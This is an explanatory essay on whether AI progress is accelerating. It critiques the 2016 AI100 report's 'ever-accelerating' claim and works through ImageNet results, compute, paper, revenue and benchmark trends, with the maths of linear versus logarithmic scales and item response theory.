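# Is AI development accelerating? The 2016 AI100 claim and how acceleration is measured

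## The 2016 AI100 report and what it means to accelerate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines that can do things people use intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, following a spoken request, playing chess or writing a program. The field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its progress since then has been uneven. Researchers made promising starts in the 1950s and 1960s, but funding and interest fell in the 1980s. Since about 2012, a family of methods called deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data, has brought a continuing run of successes.

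Many people now describe AI as accelerating. A field of research accelerates when its rate of progress rises. A field can also advance fast at a steady rate, and people living through it can easily confuse the two. The difference matters for planning, because progress over the last five years is a fair guide to the next five if the rate is steady, but too low an estimate if the rate is rising.

In September 2016, a panel of experts at Stanford University wrote that AI was advancing at an "ever-accelerating pace", a prominent early version of the claim that AI development is accelerating. The phrase appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100).

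### The panel and its charge

AI100 grew out of a smaller exercise in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, brought researchers together to discuss where AI was heading. The discussions ended with a three-day meeting at Asilomar in California. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a programme that would last a century, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes it as a periodic assessment of the field and of its influence on people, their communities and society. A standing committee runs the programme and recruits a new study panel every five years.

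In August 2015, the first standing committee, chaired by Barbara Grosz of Harvard University, wrote the study panel's instructions, *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, 2015). The committee asked the panel to identify advances that AI might make over the next fifteen years, consider how these would affect daily life, and help shape the outcome for the better. It expected some surprises, both unforeseen abilities and disruptive effects from advances that people had foreseen.

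Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the seventeen-member panel. Most members worked on AI in universities and companies, while others came from law, economics and policy. The members included Rodney Brooks, who built robots, Erik Brynjolfsson, who studied the economics of digital technology, and Ryan Calo, who taught law. The panel wrote for the general public, industry, governments, and AI researchers and their funders. It examined eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care, education and work, and left out military uses.

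The first panel's job did not include measuring the speed of the field. The standing committee wants each panel to review progress since the previous report, but the first panel had no previous report to compare with. In the preface, the committee hopes that later readers will learn from the report's failures as well as its successes in predicting where AI would go. That invites scrutiny of the report's claims, though it may seem unfair to hold seventeen people to one phrase.

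### What the panel wrote about pace

In a passage about definitions on page 12, Stone and colleagues suggest that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition of AI has probably helped the field to "grow, blossom, and advance at an ever-accelerating pace". On this view, researchers got on with their work instead of arguing about what AI was. Stone and colleagues use "probably" to hedge the cause, but they assume the acceleration itself, giving no figure, date or footnote for it before they move on to defining intelligence.

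"Ever" is too strong if it covers the whole history of AI. The report's appendix describes a period in the mid-1980s, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson calls the "AI winter", when interest in AI began to drop and funding dried up. Perhaps the panel meant only the years since the revival of the 1990s, but the text gives no starting date.

On page 6, the panel uses a similar phrase, writing that useful applications in schools, homes and hospitals are growing "at an accelerated pace". This is a claim about adoption, meaning how many people use the technology and for how many purposes. Adoption can speed up without any improvement in the technology, for instance when its price falls, and hospitals may keep using paper even as the technology improves rapidly.

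Much of the evidence in the chapters on those three places also conflicts with the claim. For homes, Stone and colleagues report "disappointingly slow growth" in the range of things robots do, fifteen years after the first commercial robot vacuum cleaner. They find that schools and universities have been slow to adopt AI because they lack money and solid evidence that it helps students learn. In health care, they blame outdated rules and poor software design for holding back research and use, and note that few hospitals had bought delivery robots. But the same chapters also report that surgical robots had come to be used in nearly three quarters of a million operations a year, and that online courses had grown so fast that some classes held tens of thousands of students. The panel's executive summary reflects this mixed picture, calling the rate of progress "patchy and unpredictable".

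Elsewhere the report emphasizes gradual progress. On page 12, a few paragraphs below the famous phrase, Stone and colleagues write that AI technologies get better "in a continual, incremental way". On page 42 they expect future advances to be gradual, without sudden jumps in technique, though they allow that a small improvement can occasionally make a new use possible. They also think it highly unlikely that AI will replace all human jobs within a generation. None of this strictly contradicts acceleration, since small steps can come at shorter and shorter intervals. "Patchy and unpredictable" is harder to reconcile with "ever-accelerating", because patchy progress must sometimes slow.

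The remaining uses of the word don't concern the overall pace of AI. The internet accelerated research on systems of many interacting programs, and a health-care law accelerated the spread of electronic patient records. The panel predicts that analyzing data from online courses will accelerate the development of teaching tools. The panel also mentions acceleration sensors in cars and, in a footnote, cites a book by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee with "Accelerating Innovation" in its subtitle as a source on jobs. The report's case that AI is accelerating therefore rests on the one sentence on page 12, with some support from the sentence about applications on page 6.

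### The evidence in the report

Stone and colleagues do give plenty of evidence that AI had made progress. They cite "dramatic improvements" in classifying photographs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and add that computers had for the first time beaten people at some narrow visual tasks. They also cite AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just won a five-game match against a human champion at the board game Go, and Google's announcement that people were making 20% of their mobile searches by voice. Self-driving cars, they write, went from failure in the desert in 2004 to city streets in 2012, in "eight short years".

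Finding out whether AI development is accelerating requires at least three measurements, made at different dates and on the same scale. One measurement gives a position, and two give an average speed. A third makes it possible to compare the speed over the earlier period with the speed over the later one.

AlphaGo's victory and the 20% share of voice searches are each a single measurement. Determining whether voice search was spreading faster would also require its share in at least two earlier years. The AI100 report gives no numbers for ImageNet, the one item for which a proper series existed.

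The account of self-driving cars comes closest to showing acceleration, because it gives a start and an end point. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the desert, and no team completed it. By 2016 Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles, and Tesla had sent its customers a software update that let their cars steer themselves under supervision. That progress was fast, but showing that it sped up requires at least one measurement in between. Five vehicles finished DARPA's second desert race in 2005, so by the simplest count, the number of finishers, a good part of the progress came early. Stone and colleagues also passed on a forecast that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020, but hardly anyone owned one that year.

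One exhibit, a small table of automatic functions in commercial cars, does include dates. Parking assistance arrived in 2003, lane-departure warnings in 2004, adaptive cruise control in 2005, blind-spot monitoring in 2007, automatic lane changing in 2015, and a function that summons a parked car in 2016. That makes four functions in the first five years, then a gap of eight years before the last two. Changing lanes on a motorway is harder than warning a driver who is drifting out of one, so the gap doesn't show that car automation slowed down. Without a measure of how big each step was, the dates are consistent with almost any pace of progress.

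The panel had few compilations of statistics to draw on. The AI Index, which began as an offshoot of AI100 and publishes yearly statistics on papers, investment and performance, first appeared in 2017. Still, a claim of acceleration needs a time series, and *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* does not contain one.

### The AI effect

Impressions are a poor substitute for such a series. In the same pages of the report, Stone and colleagues describe one reason, which they call the "AI effect": once a machine can do something, people get used to it and stop regarding it as AI. Their example is chess, which researchers treated for decades as a test of machine intelligence. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5, and critics promptly dismissed it as "brute force" rather than real intelligence. The panel notes that IBM's own scientific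 paper on the program never uses the word "intelligent".

The effect hides progress because people keep changing the list they judge it by. Suppose that in 1990 people have in mind ten things that a truly intelligent machine would do. Over the next decade researchers solve two of them, and the public replaces those with two new ones. In the decade after that, researchers solve four, and the public replaces those too. The rate of success has doubled, but anyone who looks at the list in 1990, 2000 or 2010 finds ten things that machines cannot do, and may well conclude that AI has made no progress.

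The lack of a definition can also have the opposite effect, making the field appear to grow when only the use of the label has changed. A company can apply the label "AI" to software it would have called statistics a few years earlier, and a university can do the same with a course. This complicates the claim on page 12 that the lack of a definition helps explain the acceleration. Some of the growth the panel had in mind may have been relabelling, and the vaguer the definition, the harder it is to tell how much.

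The remedy is to fix the list of tasks in advance. Researchers call a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule a benchmark. This year's programs can then be compared with last year's on the same photographs, whether or not people still think of sorting photographs as AI. Stone and colleagues suggest human ability as a natural benchmark for the field. This is sensible up to a point, but the date on which a program overtakes people at a task does not show how fast the program was improving before or after.

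The panel holds that intelligence varies in scale, speed, degree of autonomy and generality, so even with a fixed list, the overall rate of progress depends on how much weight each dimension gets. If a Go program becomes much stronger but no more general, people who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about whether that is fast progress in AI.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of AI is how good it is on a stated measure at a given moment. The rate is how much the level changes in a given time, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. If a program scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years, it gains 10 every year, so the rate is constant and there is no acceleration. If it scores 10, 20, 35 and 55, the yearly gains are 10, 15 and 20, so its progress is accelerating. If it scores 10, 30, 45 and 55, it ends at the same level as the accelerating program, but its yearly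 gains are 20, 15 and 10, so its progress is slowing.

If a level *x* changes with time, its rate of change is the first derivative, *x′*, and it is accelerating when the second derivative, *x″*, is positive. People who say that AI is "accelerating" often have evidence only about the level (it can do so much now) or the rate (it has improved so much this year).

These definitions are easy to apply to a car because distance has standard units. Ability has no natural unit, so the choice of scale can determine the result. The most important choice is between a linear and a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 15 to 16. On a logarithmic scale, they represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 8 to 16.

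A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 7 months reaches 2 after 7 months, 4 after 14, 8 after 21 and 16 after 28. On a linear scale, the gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, each larger than the last, so the quantity is accelerating, and its chart looks flat and then shoots upwards. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling is a step of the same size and takes the same time, so the chart is a straight line and growth is steady. Both descriptions are correct, and the upward turn on the linear chart doesn't mark any change in the doubling time.

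Growth accelerates on the logarithmic scale only if the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6, the third 5 and the fourth 4. The quantity reaches 16 times its starting value after 22 months, instead of the 28 it would take at a constant 7 months per doubling, and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold.

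A little calculus shows why the two scales part ways. If *y* is the natural logarithm of *x*, then the acceleration of *y* is

*y″* = *x″*/*x* − (*x′*/*x*)²

The first term is the acceleration on the linear scale, relative to the level already reached. The second is the square of the proportional growth rate. When *x* doubles at fixed intervals, the two terms are equal and *y″* is zero. Acceleration in *x* therefore produces acceleration in *y* only if *x″* is large enough for the first term to exceed the second. Other changes of scale can have the same effect. Any scale that gives better programs higher marks will show whether AI is improving, but whether the improvement is speeding up can depend on the scale chosen.

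Anything that grows by a constant percentage accelerates on a linear scale, even a savings account at 2% interest, so a claim of acceleration in that sense is easily true. For quantities that grow by multiplication, the claim is interesting only on a logarithmic scale, where it means that the doubling time is getting shorter. Stone and colleagues do not say which they meant.

### Six years of ImageNet

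The panel could have tested its phrase on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the percentage of photographs for which none of the guesses was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) gives the winning results from 2010 to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), by the winning team at Microsoft. Here are the six winning errors, with three ways to calculate the progress from each year to the next.

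| Year | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in percentage points | Share of remaining errors removed (%) | Images per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 46 | 27.8 |

Measured in percentage points, the error fell most in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that cut it by 9.4 points. No later year came close, and the 2015 winner cut the error by a third as much. By this measure, progress jumped once and has been slower since.

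The order changes when each gain is measured as a share of the remaining errors. The 2012 network removed 36% of them, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 removed 43% and 46%. On this logarithmic reading, the error would halve in about 18 months at the 2012 pace and about 13 months at the 2015 pace. So progress sped up overall, although it slowed in 2013, when the halving time was about two years.

The last column, which makes progress look best, shows how many photographs the program handles, on average, per error. The yearly gains are 0.3, 2.2, 2.4, 6.4 and 12.9. They rise every year, so on this scale the panel's "ever-accelerating" would be literally true of the whole series.

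All three columns are calculated from the same six numbers. Which one matters most depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who has to correct the program's mistakes by hand saved the most work in 2012, when corrections per hundred pictures fell by more than nine. Someone who wants to let the program run unattended cares about the interval between mistakes, which grew the most in 2015.

Progress measured in percentage points eventually slows on any benchmark with a maximum score, whatever happens to the underlying ability. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches 6.7%, it can fall by at most 6.7 points, and a drop as large as the one in 2012 is no longer possible. Proportional measures avoid this problem for a while, until the remaining errors are mostly on pictures with wrong or ambiguous labels. By 2017, the contest's last year, the winning error rate was a little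 over 2%, and the test could barely distinguish between the best programs. Researchers call this saturation, and it is one reason they have since looked for a common scale that combines many benchmarks.

ImageNet also tests only one task, image classification. The proportional reading gives decent evidence that progress on this task sped up between 2010 and 2015. We would need much more evidence to say the same of AI as a whole, because Stone and colleagues found explosive progress on photographs from the web but nothing like it on medical scans.

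### What researchers thought at the time

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey that provides more direct evidence on acceleration and covers more than one task. The survey was sent to about 1,600 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 answered. When asked whether progress in machine learning had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first.

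The question is a suitable test of acceleration because it asks people to compare two rates, a comparison that the evidence in the AI100 report does not permit. The majority of 67 to 10 is also too lopsided to be an accident of who happened to reply. When Stone's panel wrote, the belief that AI was accelerating was clearly widespread among people working in the field.

It is unclear how much this belief proves. The median respondent had been in the field for six years, so a typical answer compares roughly 2013 to 2016 with 2010 to 2013. That is a short period, and its first half already includes the breakthrough of 2012. Someone with thirty years in the field would have been comparing the deep-learning boom with the aftermath of the AI winter, so the two respondents would give the same answer for quite different reasons.

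The choice of respondents also biases the result, because they were authors at machine-learning conferences and worked in the branch of AI that was doing best. Stone and colleagues list several approaches that were losing attention at the same time, including automated planning, theorem proving and logic-based reasoning. A survey of researchers in those areas might have given a different result. People may also remember recent advances better than old ones, and junior researchers see less of what is going on than they do three years later.

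The survey also didn't define "faster", so each respondent had to choose a scale. If progress doubles at a steady rate, a researcher who thinks in absolute gains will call it faster in the second half of their career, because the later gains are larger, while one who thinks in proportions will say the pace stayed the same. The survey therefore can't show whether the 67% had noticed a shortening of the doubling time or ordinary exponential growth. It is fair evidence that progress felt faster, but weak evidence about whether the doubling time shortened.

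### The later AI100 reports

The second AI100 panel, unlike the first, had an earlier report to measure progress against. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021) found major progress since 2016 in almost all the standard branches of AI, including vision, speech, language and robot control. It emphasized that AI had moved out of the laboratory into everyday life and had begun to cause harm there.

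These conclusions describe the level AI had reached and how far it had advanced in five years. To determine whether progress had accelerated, the panel would have had to compare 2016 to 2021 with 2011 to 2016 on a common measure, which it did not attempt. The panel called the progress "remarkable," but the previous five years could have been just as remarkable. The two reports together give a strong sense that AI was advancing, but neither gives a figure for whether progress had sped up.

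The third report came out in November 2026, from a panel of twelve led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. AI100 now has each panel answer a set of standing questions and compare its findings with those of the previous panel, which makes the reports easier to compare. But the findings are still the opinions of different experts, each used to what the machines of their day can do, so the AI effect can influence the comparison too.

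The new panel makes a stronger claim about pace than its predecessor. In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Smith (2026) reports that the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and notes that few people had predicted where AI would be. If that is right, the rate from 2021 to 2026 was higher than in any earlier period, so it must have risen at some point. This is a claim of acceleration, and a more definite one than "ever-accelerating" because it names the years. It leaves open when the rate rose, which could have been a single jump in 2022 with no change since. The failure to predict where AI would be is weaker evidence of acceleration, since forecasters who expect too little will be surprised by steady progress too.

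The panel is more careful about the future. It expects the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the current pace holds, which is a forecast of steady speed. It also sees trouble for the method behind most of the recent gains, building models with ever more data and computing power. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, this is because new high-quality data is running short and computing for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel looks to better algorithms, smaller models and more time for a model to reason before it answers. Whether these will keep up the pace is a question about what causes progress, and a shortage of data does not by itself mean that progress has slowed. The panel also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it, which would be true of any field moving fast enough, even at a constant speed.

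## Counting papers, money, computing power and attention

AI100 helped start the AI Index in 2017 to supply the kind of data the 2016 panel had lacked. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived it, thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI. Russ Altman, then AI100's faculty director, wanted "a more continuous set of collected metrics" between the panels' reports, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*.

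*The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the first edition of the index that Stanford HAI now publishes, tracked at least 18 measures. It divides most of them into measures of "how much" activity there is, such as conference attendance and venture capital, and "how good" the programs are, such as tests of image recognition or theorem proving. The "how much" measures are the easiest to collect, because publishers, universities and investors already keep the records.

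In 2017, researchers were publishing nine times as many AI papers a year as 20 years earlier, and there were 14 times as many active AI startups as in 2000. But each figure compares only two dates, which is too few to show acceleration. The first edition also combined papers, course enrolment and venture capital into a "Vibrancy Index", the first attempt at a single number for the whole field. VentureBeat noted that the index had fallen slightly, as had venture capital. The other two measures had not fallen, so the drop in venture capital explains the index's decline.

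Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* is the ninth and latest edition. Its nine chapters cover subjects including research, technical performance, medicine, education and public opinion. It tracks notable models, computing capacity, data centres, energy use, software projects, patents and how researchers move between countries.

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can often estimate it even when the developer keeps it secret, from the chips used and the length of the training run, or from the size of the model and its training data.

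Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected such figures for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From around 2010, training compute doubled about every 6 months, which is acceleration even on the logarithmic scale. The early estimate rests on only 19 systems, but the uncertainty ranges are far apart, at 17 to 29 months before the change and 4 to 9 months after it.

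Shorter periods give much less stable answers. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI studied 15 systems and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Another researcher, Alex Lyzhov, then found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because the largest model of 2020 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017. A reader comparing the two results would have thought that growth had collapsed.

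Sevilla and colleagues offer another explanation. In late 2015 a few companies began training models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems. The compute used to train these large models followed a separate, slower trend, doubling about every 10 months. The earlier studies included too few systems to distinguish the two groups. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they first sorted the systems by intuition and that other readings of the data are possible.

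Sevilla now directs Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the series up to date. In 2024 Epoch AI found growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010, still a doubling about every 6 months. Its newest estimate, in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The range for that estimate is 4 to 6 times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months, which includes the older rate. Growth in training compute therefore seems to have sped up once, around 2010, and to have stayed roughly steady since.

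Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy hardware after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI cautions that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

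Stanford HAI gives a higher figure, 3.3 times a year since 2022, for the total of all chips sold so far. This total was equivalent to 0.19 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2022. In the same quarter of the next three years it was 1.04 million, 4.98 million and 16.54 million, so it grew 5.5-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 3.3-fold. Part of that slowdown is an artifact of the count, which begins in 2022 and leaves out older chips, because any running total that starts from zero grows very fast at first.

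### Papers

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. At the pace of the first eight years, submissions would take about seven and a half years to double. In the last two years they almost doubled, so the writing of papers has clearly accelerated.

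AI is one cause of the rise. Boboris, announcing a new limit of two papers a month per submitter, writes that AI tools contribute by making parts of research faster and easier. The volunteer moderators were also seeing more thin papers on narrow questions. The limit did not immediately reverse the trend, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at about 42,000. In mathematics, the share of new arXiv papers acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

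This changes what a paper count measures, because a paper today may represent much less human work than one did in 2016. Twice as many papers could mean twice as much research, or the same amount of research split into more papers. The rise suggests that AI tools have become more useful to scientists, but it could also come from wider use of the same tools.

The arXiv totals also cover every subject, from astronomy to economics. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who opposes the new limit, writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. Some of that growth may come from relabelling, since authors choose the category themselves.

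The AI Index tries to count AI papers wherever they appear, but its counts depend heavily on how it defines an AI paper. The first edition found nearly 20,000 for 2016, as the World Economic Forum (2017) reported. The 2026 edition finds about 102,000 for 2013, five times as many in an earlier year. Between the two editions, the Index changed its database and began using a program to sort papers by topic. Combining the old and new figures in one series would therefore greatly overstate the growth in research.

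Within the new series, the number of AI papers rose from 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Growth averaged about 9% a year but was only 6.3% in 2024. By this count, growth in AI research was slowing slightly just before arXiv's totals rose sharply. The Index has no figures yet for 2025 or 2026, which may well show a jump.

### Money

Capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, indicates how much the largest technology companies are investing in AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). They plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That would be an increase of about 80% in a year, though a single growth rate can't show acceleration. The totals also include spending that has little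 to do with AI, such as the money Amazon puts into warehouses.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because a dollar buys more each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49% a year on average since 2023. But it hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing the two periods would show a dramatic acceleration that came only from the change of product.

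Most of the world's AI computing power doesn't go to the companies that build the most advanced models either. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the total supply because others held so much of it. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while new capacity grows 2.5-fold. Once the two companies use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as it does. Money may also run short. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

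Revenue is a different kind of measure because it depends on whether customers find the product worth paying for. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling time fell from about 7 months to 5 and then to 4, which is the pattern acceleration should produce.

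Todd explains why it may mean less than it seems. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If one company earns 10 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and multiplies its revenue by ten, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, then to 190 and 1,270. The total grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth has sped up, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. The same happens with any total whose parts grow at different steady rates.

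The mix of companies can't explain everything, because Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubted this could last, since there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many new customers, and growth did slow. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter is still nearly 5 times a year, but the total that had seemed to be accelerating in the spring depended heavily on Anthropic's exceptional months.

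### Attention

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz measured press attention in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They searched 30 years of New York Times articles, up to 2016, and had readers rate the passages that mentioned AI. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009. It was more hopeful than fearful throughout, though worries about losing control of the technology had grown in recent years. Press coverage of AI had therefore been increasing for several years when Stone's panel wrote its sentence about an ever-accelerating pace.

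A newer measure tracks programmers' attention. Users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, can star projects that interest them. Stanford HAI counts 14 million new stars for AI projects in 2023 and 18.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 14% a year. By this measure, interest grew quite slowly during two of the field's busiest years.

Attention can also jump when the technology has hardly changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI became front-page news within weeks. The company had finished training the underlying model early that year and had already sold programmers access to similar models. The main change in November was that anyone could type a question into a free web page. A count of newspaper articles would therefore show a leap at the end of 2022 without a matching leap in what the best models could do.

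### Inputs and results

Computing power, research effort and most spending are inputs to AI development, and writers often use them as evidence of what the finished systems can do. *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, 2024), for example, cites the 6-month doubling of training compute to support a statement that AI is advancing at an unprecedented pace. But compute could double every 6 months while the models barely improved.

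The relation between the two is probably closer to a logarithm. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a model's ability, *A*. If *C* is the compute, then

*A* = *a* + *b* ln *C*

where *a* and *b* are constants. If compute grows exponentially at a steady rate *g*, then ln *C* rises by *g* every year, and *A* rises by *b* × *g* every year. An explosive curve for compute becomes a straight line for ability. Ability accelerates only if compute starts to grow at a faster percentage rate, or if developers find a way to get more out of each doubling.

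The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best scores on it have risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training compute grew about fivefold a year over the same period. Epoch AI puts the pace for models that do not reason in this way at only 6 points a year. Faster growth in training compute can't explain the difference, because training compute has kept to the same trend since 2020, and growth in newly sold chip capacity slowed.

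One important input, the size of pretraining runs, even stopped growing for a time. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this "pause, not a halt" partly to companies running out of chips and partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Anyone who looked only at the size of pretraining runs would have thought AI was slowing down, even though developers were learning to get more from each chip.

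Counts of papers and models can fail to reflect large gains in AI performance, as happened in 2024. AI publications grew by 6.3%, and the number of notable models on Epoch AI's list fell from 119 to 98. But the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 4.4% to 71.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A single benchmark can overstate progress, and the fall in notable models may shrink as Epoch AI adds older ones to its list.

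The indicators also show different rates of growth. The table converts five of them to the same unit, the factor by which each grew in a year.

| Indicator | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of milestone systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1.5 times (1952–2010) | 4.3 times (2010–2022) |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips (Epoch AI) | 6 times (2023) | 2.5 times (since 2024) |
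| arXiv submissions in all subjects (Boboris) | 1.10 times (2016–2024) | 1.40 times (2024–2026) |
| AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 1.09 times (2013–2023) | 1.06 times (2024) |
| Revenue of leading AI companies (Todd) | 3.2 times (2024) | 4.7 times (2025) |

Three of the five measures (compute, arXiv and revenue) sped up and two (chips and publications) slowed down, over periods that hardly match. Someone could therefore argue for or against acceleration by choosing which measures to cite.

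Even so, these counts have advantages over test scores. Their records are longer. The compute series begins in 1952 and the newspaper study in 1986, while most benchmarks that can still distinguish between today's best models are only a few years old. Acceleration is hard to see in a short series, as the contradictory compute studies of 2018 and 2021 showed. Counts also have natural units, which ability lacks, so their doubling times are well defined. Researchers who use counts also don't have to decide which tests matter or worry that developers have trained their models to do well on them.

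Inputs can also give early warning of a slowdown. Companies order chips and start building data centres a year or more before they train models on them, so a sharp fall in construction would be a good reason to expect slower progress later, unless better methods made up for it. The compute series would also have been useful to the panel in 2016. It supports "accelerating" for the resources going into AI around 2010, but not "ever-accelerating", because the doubling time has stayed near 6 months since.

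## Putting scores from different tests on one scale

Test scores are more direct evidence of what AI systems can do than counts of chips or papers, but few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on their method of joining many short records of test scores into one long one.

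### Why one benchmark is not enough

A new benchmark is often so hard that every existing model scores close to zero, or close to what random guessing would earn, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better.

Scores then rise steeply as models become able to answer the questions. Eventually the best models get nearly everything right and the benchmark saturates, as ImageNet did. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a 2019 common-sense test, even though o3 is stronger.

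The score on a single benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve, even if models improve at a steady rate. The curve steepens while the test is hard and flattens once it becomes easy, so progress across the same models can seem to speed up on a hard test and slow down on an easy one.

Two mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data show how much this matters. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 58% on a practice version of an American school competition and 3% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, released that August, scored 87% and 20%. The later model's score was 1.5 times as high on the easier test and nearly seven times as high on FrontierMath. In percentage points, however, the gain was larger on the easier test (29 points) than on FrontierMath (17 points).

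### The item response model

People who set exams faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they often need to compare students who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, treats each result as the outcome of a contest between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In its two-parameter form, the chance of success is

σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

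where *θ* is ability, *b* is difficulty and *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope *a* determines how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. With a large *a*, the chance of success jumps from near zero to near certainty over a small range of ability.

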